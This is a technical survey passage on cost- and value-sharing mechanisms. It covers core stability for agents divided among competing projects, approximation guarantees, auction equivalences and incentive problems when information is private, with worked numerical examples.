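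With equal shares, the Moulin mechanism never provides the good when both players want it, because one declines to pay 1/2 and the other then declines to pay 1. Each player therefore spends all their credits in the periods when only they want it, for an average value of 1/4 per period. If they had shared the good whenever both wanted it, they would still have used it in half of all periods, but each would have received an average of almost 3/8 per period, nearly 1.5 times as much.

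The loss disappears for one good if software bids for the players and each player chooses only a constant that scales their value. The planner can then provide the good to everyone whenever the scaled values add up to at least the cost, and charge each player in proportion to their scaled value. The outcome is in the core, up to an error that vanishes over time. If players could change their bids each period, they would understate their values when they expected others to pay.

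Both guarantees apply to equilibria in which everyone's credits last. Other equilibria can exist, because a player whose partners spend their credits too fast may do best to spend quickly too, while there are still partners to share with.

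## Agents divided among competing projects

Newcomers usually help existing members when a group shares the cost of a service, but they can hurt them when the group shares the value of its work, because a newcomer to a crowded project may add less value than they take as their share.

Anshelevich and Sekar (2015), in *Computing Stable Coalitions*, study this problem for a fixed list of different projects, such as when a firm divides its employees into teams or a funding agency steers researchers towards particular problems. Each project k has a known value v_k(S) when a team S of agents works on it, and adding an agent never lowers this value. The planner assigns each agent to one project and pays agent i a reward p_i. The rewards are budget-balanced if they add up to the total value created.

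### What agents can do if they are unhappy

Let S_k be the team on project k. Anshelevich and Sekar call budget-balanced rewards *core-stable* if, for every project k and every group T of agents,

Σ_{i ∈ S_k ∪ T} p_i ≥ v_k(S_k ∪ T).

The members of T may come from several projects. They cannot displace the agents already on project k, so they must share the enlarged team's value with them. If T is empty, the condition requires each team to earn at least the value it creates, and budget balance makes the two equal. So under the condition, a group that moves to project k can add no more to the project's value than the group's members already earn.

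The usual core condition assumes unlimited copies of one project, so any group can leave and start its own. Suppose a project creates a value of 3 with one agent, 5 with two and 6 with three. With unlimited copies, each of three agents could earn 3 alone, so keeping them together would take 9, but the team creates only 6. If the project exists only once, the agents cannot leave to start another copy, and every division of the 6 is stable.

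The new condition covers moves to only one project at a time. Suppose agent 1 alone would create 10 on project A or 9 on project B. Agent 2 alone would create 9 on A and nothing on B, and the two together would create only 10 on A. If both work on A and agent 1 receives the whole 10, the outcome is stable, because agent 1 would earn only 9 on B. But the agents could create 18 if agent 1 worked on B and agent 2 stayed on A. The condition doesn't include what agent 2 would create on A after agent 1 left.

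### Why rewards cannot always rise with the team

The counterpart of cross-monotonic cost shares is Sprumont's population monotonic scheme, in which no agent's reward falls when others join the team. A project's value is *subadditive* if a team is worth at most the sum of its parts, that is, v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T). For such a project, budget-balanced rewards can meet Sprumont's condition only if the value is additive, meaning that each agent adds the same amount to every team.

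To prove this, we compare each agent's reward in S with their reward when working alone:

v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} x(i, S) ≥ Σ_{i∈S} x(i, {i}) = Σ_{i∈S} v({i}).

The equalities come from budget balance, and the inequality holds because rewards never fall as a team grows. Subadditivity gives the opposite inequality, v(S) ≤ Σ_{i∈S} v({i}), so the two sides are equal and v is additive. Each agent must then earn exactly v({i}) in every team. The project worth 3, 5 and 6 is not additive, so it has no such rewards.

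If a project's value is submodular, the planner can apply the Shapley value or incremental shares to v instead of C. The resulting shares never rise as the team grows, so they are formally cross-monotonic. But agents receive these shares instead of paying them, which reverses the effect on their decisions. The reward offers get better as players leave, whereas the price offers in a Moulin mechanism get worse.

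Suppose the planner runs the same procedure, with equal rewards, for the project worth 3, 5 and 6, and each of three agents privately needs at least 2.2 to work. The first offer is 2 each. All three decline, so nobody works, although any one of them would work alone for 3. If agent 1 claims to need only 2, the other two decline and agent 1 gets 3, gaining 0.8 by lying unilaterally. The same problem arose for services whose cost per person rises as more people use them.

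### Two projects and four agents

Crowding can rule out stability even when the planner knows everything. In Anshelevich and Sekar's example, project 1 is worth 4 to a team of all four agents and 2 to any smaller team. Project 2 is worth slightly more than 1 to any team, say 1.1. Both values are subadditive, and no budget-balanced rewards are stable:

| Agents on project 1 | Agents on project 2 | Value created | Move that upsets the assignment |
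|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | Someone earns at most 1 and can create 1.1 on project 2 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | The others | 3.1 | Those on project 2 join project 1, and all four create 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.1 | All four move to project 1 and create 4 |

An outsider could solve the problem by contributing 0.4. All four agents would then work on project 1 for 1.1 each.

The trouble comes from project 1, where the fourth agent doubles the value from 2 to 4. The core conditions for sharing a cost, with value in place of cost, require that no three agents earn more than the 2 they would create without the fourth. No division of the 4 meets this requirement. Each agent belongs to three of the four possible groups of three, so the rewards could total at most 4 × 2 / 3 = 8/3.

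Values that allow such a division for every team are called *fractionally subadditive*, or XOS, and include all submodular values. Anshelevich and Sekar show that stable rewards always exist for such values. The planner chooses the assignment that creates the most value and divides each project's value in this way. If a group leaves a project, that project loses at most what the group earned there. The group can't add more than that to another project, because the move would then raise the total value above its maximum.

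### What (4,4), (2,2) and (1,2) mean

The best assignment can be computationally hard to find, and for some subadditive values no assignment is stable. Anshelevich and Sekar therefore look for an *(α, c)-core-stable* solution:

- The first number, α, limits the subsidy. The rewards that keep everyone in place total at most α times the value created, and an outsider pays the difference.
- The second number, c, limits the lost value. The assignment creates at least 1/c of the greatest possible value.

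A planner without a sponsor can instead divide all the rewards by α. The rewards then total at most the value created, but groups may gain by moving. Anshelevich and Sekar interpret α here as a switching cost, since agents may stay unless they can earn sufficiently more elsewhere.

| Value of each project | Solution that an algorithm can find quickly |
|---|---|
| Subadditive | (4, 4) |
| Subadditive and *anonymous* (depends only on the team's size) | (2, 2) |
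| Fractionally subadditive | (1 + ε, 1.58) |
| Submodular | (1, 2) or (1 + ε, 1.58) |

Here ε can be any positive number, and 1.58 is e/(e − 1) rounded. The guarantee for general subadditive values is weak, because in the worst case the assignment creates a quarter of the possible value and the sponsor pays three times the value the agents create. No sponsor is needed when values are submodular.

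To find the (1,2) solution, the planner repeatedly assigns one agent to one project, choosing the pair that adds the most value, and pays the agent that amount. When agent i was assigned, joining any other project would have added no more than i's reward. By submodularity, it would still add no more than that now that the project's team has grown. A group that joined another project would likewise add no more than its members' total reward, because a group adds at most the sum of what its members would add separately. This procedure can lose almost half the value. In the example with projects A and B, it assigns agent 1 to A for 10, after which agent 2 can add nothing.

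When values are anonymous, the planner repeatedly picks the group and project with the highest added value per member, and pays each member twice that amount. In the four-agent example, one agent goes to project 1 for a value of 2 and another to project 2 for 1.1. The other two add nothing. The rewards total 6.2 for work worth 3.1, which is more than stability requires here. Anshelevich and Sekar show that the planner can also pay all members of a team equally.

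The factor of 2 is nevertheless unavoidable in general. Suppose there are 100 agents. Project 1 creates a value of 100 if all of them work on it and 50 with any smaller team, while project 2 creates a value of 2 with any team. If everyone works on project 1, each agent must earn at least 2 to keep them from switching to project 2, so the rewards total at least 200. Any other assignment creates a value of at most 52, but the rewards must total at least 100 to stop everyone from joining project 1. The ratio of rewards to value created is therefore at least 1.92, and it approaches 2 as the number of agents and the values for project 1 grow in proportion.

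If project 2 is worth 10 instead, keeping the best assignment requires a reward of 10 for each of the 100 agents on project 1, so the sponsor pays 1,000 for work worth 100. Sending one agent to project 2 lowers the value to 60, but rewards totaling 100 are then enough, for instance 50 for that agent and 50 shared equally among the other 99.

### Turning an assignment into a stable one

For general subadditive values, Anshelevich and Sekar start with any assignment that creates a good part of the possible value and make it stable. They use prices from a linear program in which the planner can assign fractions of teams. Each agent i has a price p*_i and each project k has a price z*_k, such that for every team S

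Σ_{i∈S} p*_i + z*_k ≥ v_k(S).

The prices add up to the most value that fractional teams could create. In the example with four agents, prices of 2/3 for each agent, 4/3 for project 1 and about 0.43 for project 2 satisfy these conditions and total about 4.43.

1. Pay each agent their own price plus an equal part of their project's price. If all four agents work on project 1, each earns 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. This prevents moves to any project that already has a team, because the agents there and the newcomers together already earn at least the value of the enlarged team. But nobody receives the price of an empty project, so an agent can still gain by moving to project 2.
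2. Let agents move one at a time to empty projects where they would create more alone than they earn. In the example, one agent moves to project 2.
3. Check whether each original team still creates at least half of its original value, counting what its former members create elsewhere. In the example it does, since 2 + 1.1 is more than half of 4.
4. If a team fails this test, those who left must be worth more than half of the original value by themselves, because the value is subadditive and those who stayed are worth less than half. Bring the leavers back and send the same number of those who stayed to the new projects instead. There are always enough of them, because more than half of such a team stayed.
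5. Let any members who are left over move to the remaining empty projects if they would create more there than they earn. Then share out the prices again, with adjustments that keep the returning agents from leaving.

In the example, the three agents on project 1 now earn about 1.11 each and the agent on project 2 earns 1.1. If all four joined project 1, they would create 4, which is less than the 4.43 they earn. The total rewards are about 1.43 times the value actually created.

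An algorithm by Uriel Feige finds the original assignment, which is worth at least half the total of the prices. The final assignment keeps at least half of that value, so it is worth at least a quarter of the total. Since the rewards never exceed the total, this gives the (4,4) result. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than half the greatest possible value for subadditive projects, so a factor-of-2 improvement may be possible.

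### Projects as bidders

The problem is equivalent to an auction in which each project is a buyer and each agent is an item. Buyers bid separately on every item, and the highest bidder for each item wins it and pays the second-highest bid.

A stable solution gives an equilibrium if each buyer bids the corresponding agent's reward for each item they win and zero for the rest. To win more items, a buyer would have to outbid the rewards for those items, and by stability the extra items are worth no more than that. No buyer therefore gains by changing their bids. Conversely, every equilibrium in which no buyer bids more in total for the items they win than those items are worth gives a stable solution.

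Results about stability therefore apply to auctions too. In the example with 100 agents and a second project worth 10, some buyer in every equilibrium bids at least five times what their items are worth. Dütting and Kesselheim (2016), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, study what happens when buyers take turns revising their bids. For fractionally subadditive values, suitable revisions create at least a third of the greatest possible value once every buyer has had a turn, even if the bids never settle. For subadditive values and m items, the guaranteed fraction is of order 1/log m, and they prove that no such process can do much better unless buyers bid more for all the items together than the items are worth.

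### Where private information comes in

Anshelevich and Sekar assume that the planner knows what every team would create on every project, so the agents have nothing to report and the question of strategy-proofness does not arise. They mention Moulin's cross-monotonic mechanisms as related work for a single project or service, but they neither extend them to several projects nor prove that an extension is impossible. The example with four agents rules out exact stability for some subadditive projects, whether or not anyone can lie. For submodular and fractionally subadditive projects, stable rewards always exist, but they leave open whether a strategy-proof mechanism could find them.

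The procedure behind the (1,2) result would not be strategy-proof if agents' abilities were private. Suppose the projects have the following values:

| Team | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |

If the planner knows these values, it assigns agent 2 to A, creating 5, and agent 1 to B, creating 3. If agent 1 falsely claims to create 5.5 alone on A and the planner believes the claim, agent 1 goes to A and agent 2 goes to B. Even if the planner then pays agent 1 only the 4 that project A actually creates, agent 1 gains 1 by lying. The total value falls from 8 to 7.5.

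Auctions can deal with private values, but the buyers, who correspond to the projects, hold the private information. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) shows that if buyers have subadditive values drawn independently at random and do not overbid, every equilibrium creates on average at least a quarter of the greatest possible value. This guarantee is about equilibria of strategic bidding, not truth-telling.

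*Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013) models participants who divide their effort among several projects without full information about each other. If each project rewards its contributors according to what they add to it, every equilibrium creates on average at least half of the greatest possible value. The share can be as low as half because participants may crowd into a project of low value that is very likely to succeed. These rewards do not make truth-telling optimal or guarantee core stability.

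Several later models add hidden effort or private costs, but none requires core stability. In *Multi-Project Contracts* by Alon, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), a firm assigns each agent to at most one project and cannot see whether the agent works. It knows each agent's cost and each team's chance of success, and it pays agents only if their project succeeds. The payment must be at least the agent's cost divided by the amount they add to the project's chance of success.

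These payments rise as more agents join a project. Suppose a project that earns 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 with one agent and 0.7 with two, and each agent's effort costs 0.1. One agent working alone needs a payment of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With two agents, each raises the chance of success by only 0.2 and so needs 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which leaves the firm nothing. Alon and colleagues give an algorithm that earns the firm at least a constant fraction of the greatest possible profit when the chances of success are fractionally subadditive.

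Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, make the costs private but consider only one project, such as a platform that pays creators from a fixed budget B. Each creator decides whether to take part, and the platform does not ask about costs. If it pays creator i

B · [v(S) − v(S∖{i})] / v(S)

and v is submodular, there is always an equilibrium in which each creator makes a definite choice. If each creator's cost is small compared with the budget, every such equilibrium creates nearly half the value that the platform could get if it knew the costs. No deterministic payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. Payments based on the Shapley value, which works so well for submodular costs, can leave the creators with no such equilibrium at all.

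*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) comes closest to combining several projects with truthful reports. Agents privately know their costs and chances of success, each task goes to at most one agent, and the firm cannot see the agents' effort. With a single task, only the ratio of cost to chance of success matters for an agent's incentives. An agent with a cost of 0.2 and a chance of 0.5 will work for any payment for success of at least 0.4. The firm can then maximise its profit with a simple mechanism in which truth-telling is best for each agent, whatever the others report.

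With several tasks, an agent has a different ratio for each one, and this simple solution no longer works. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two agents and two tasks in which no mechanism is optimal, because the firm can always earn a little more by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for success in them. For a fixed number of agents, they show how to compute a mechanism whose profit comes as close as desired to the limit. Under this mechanism, truth-telling is best for each agent on average over what the others might report, which is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness.
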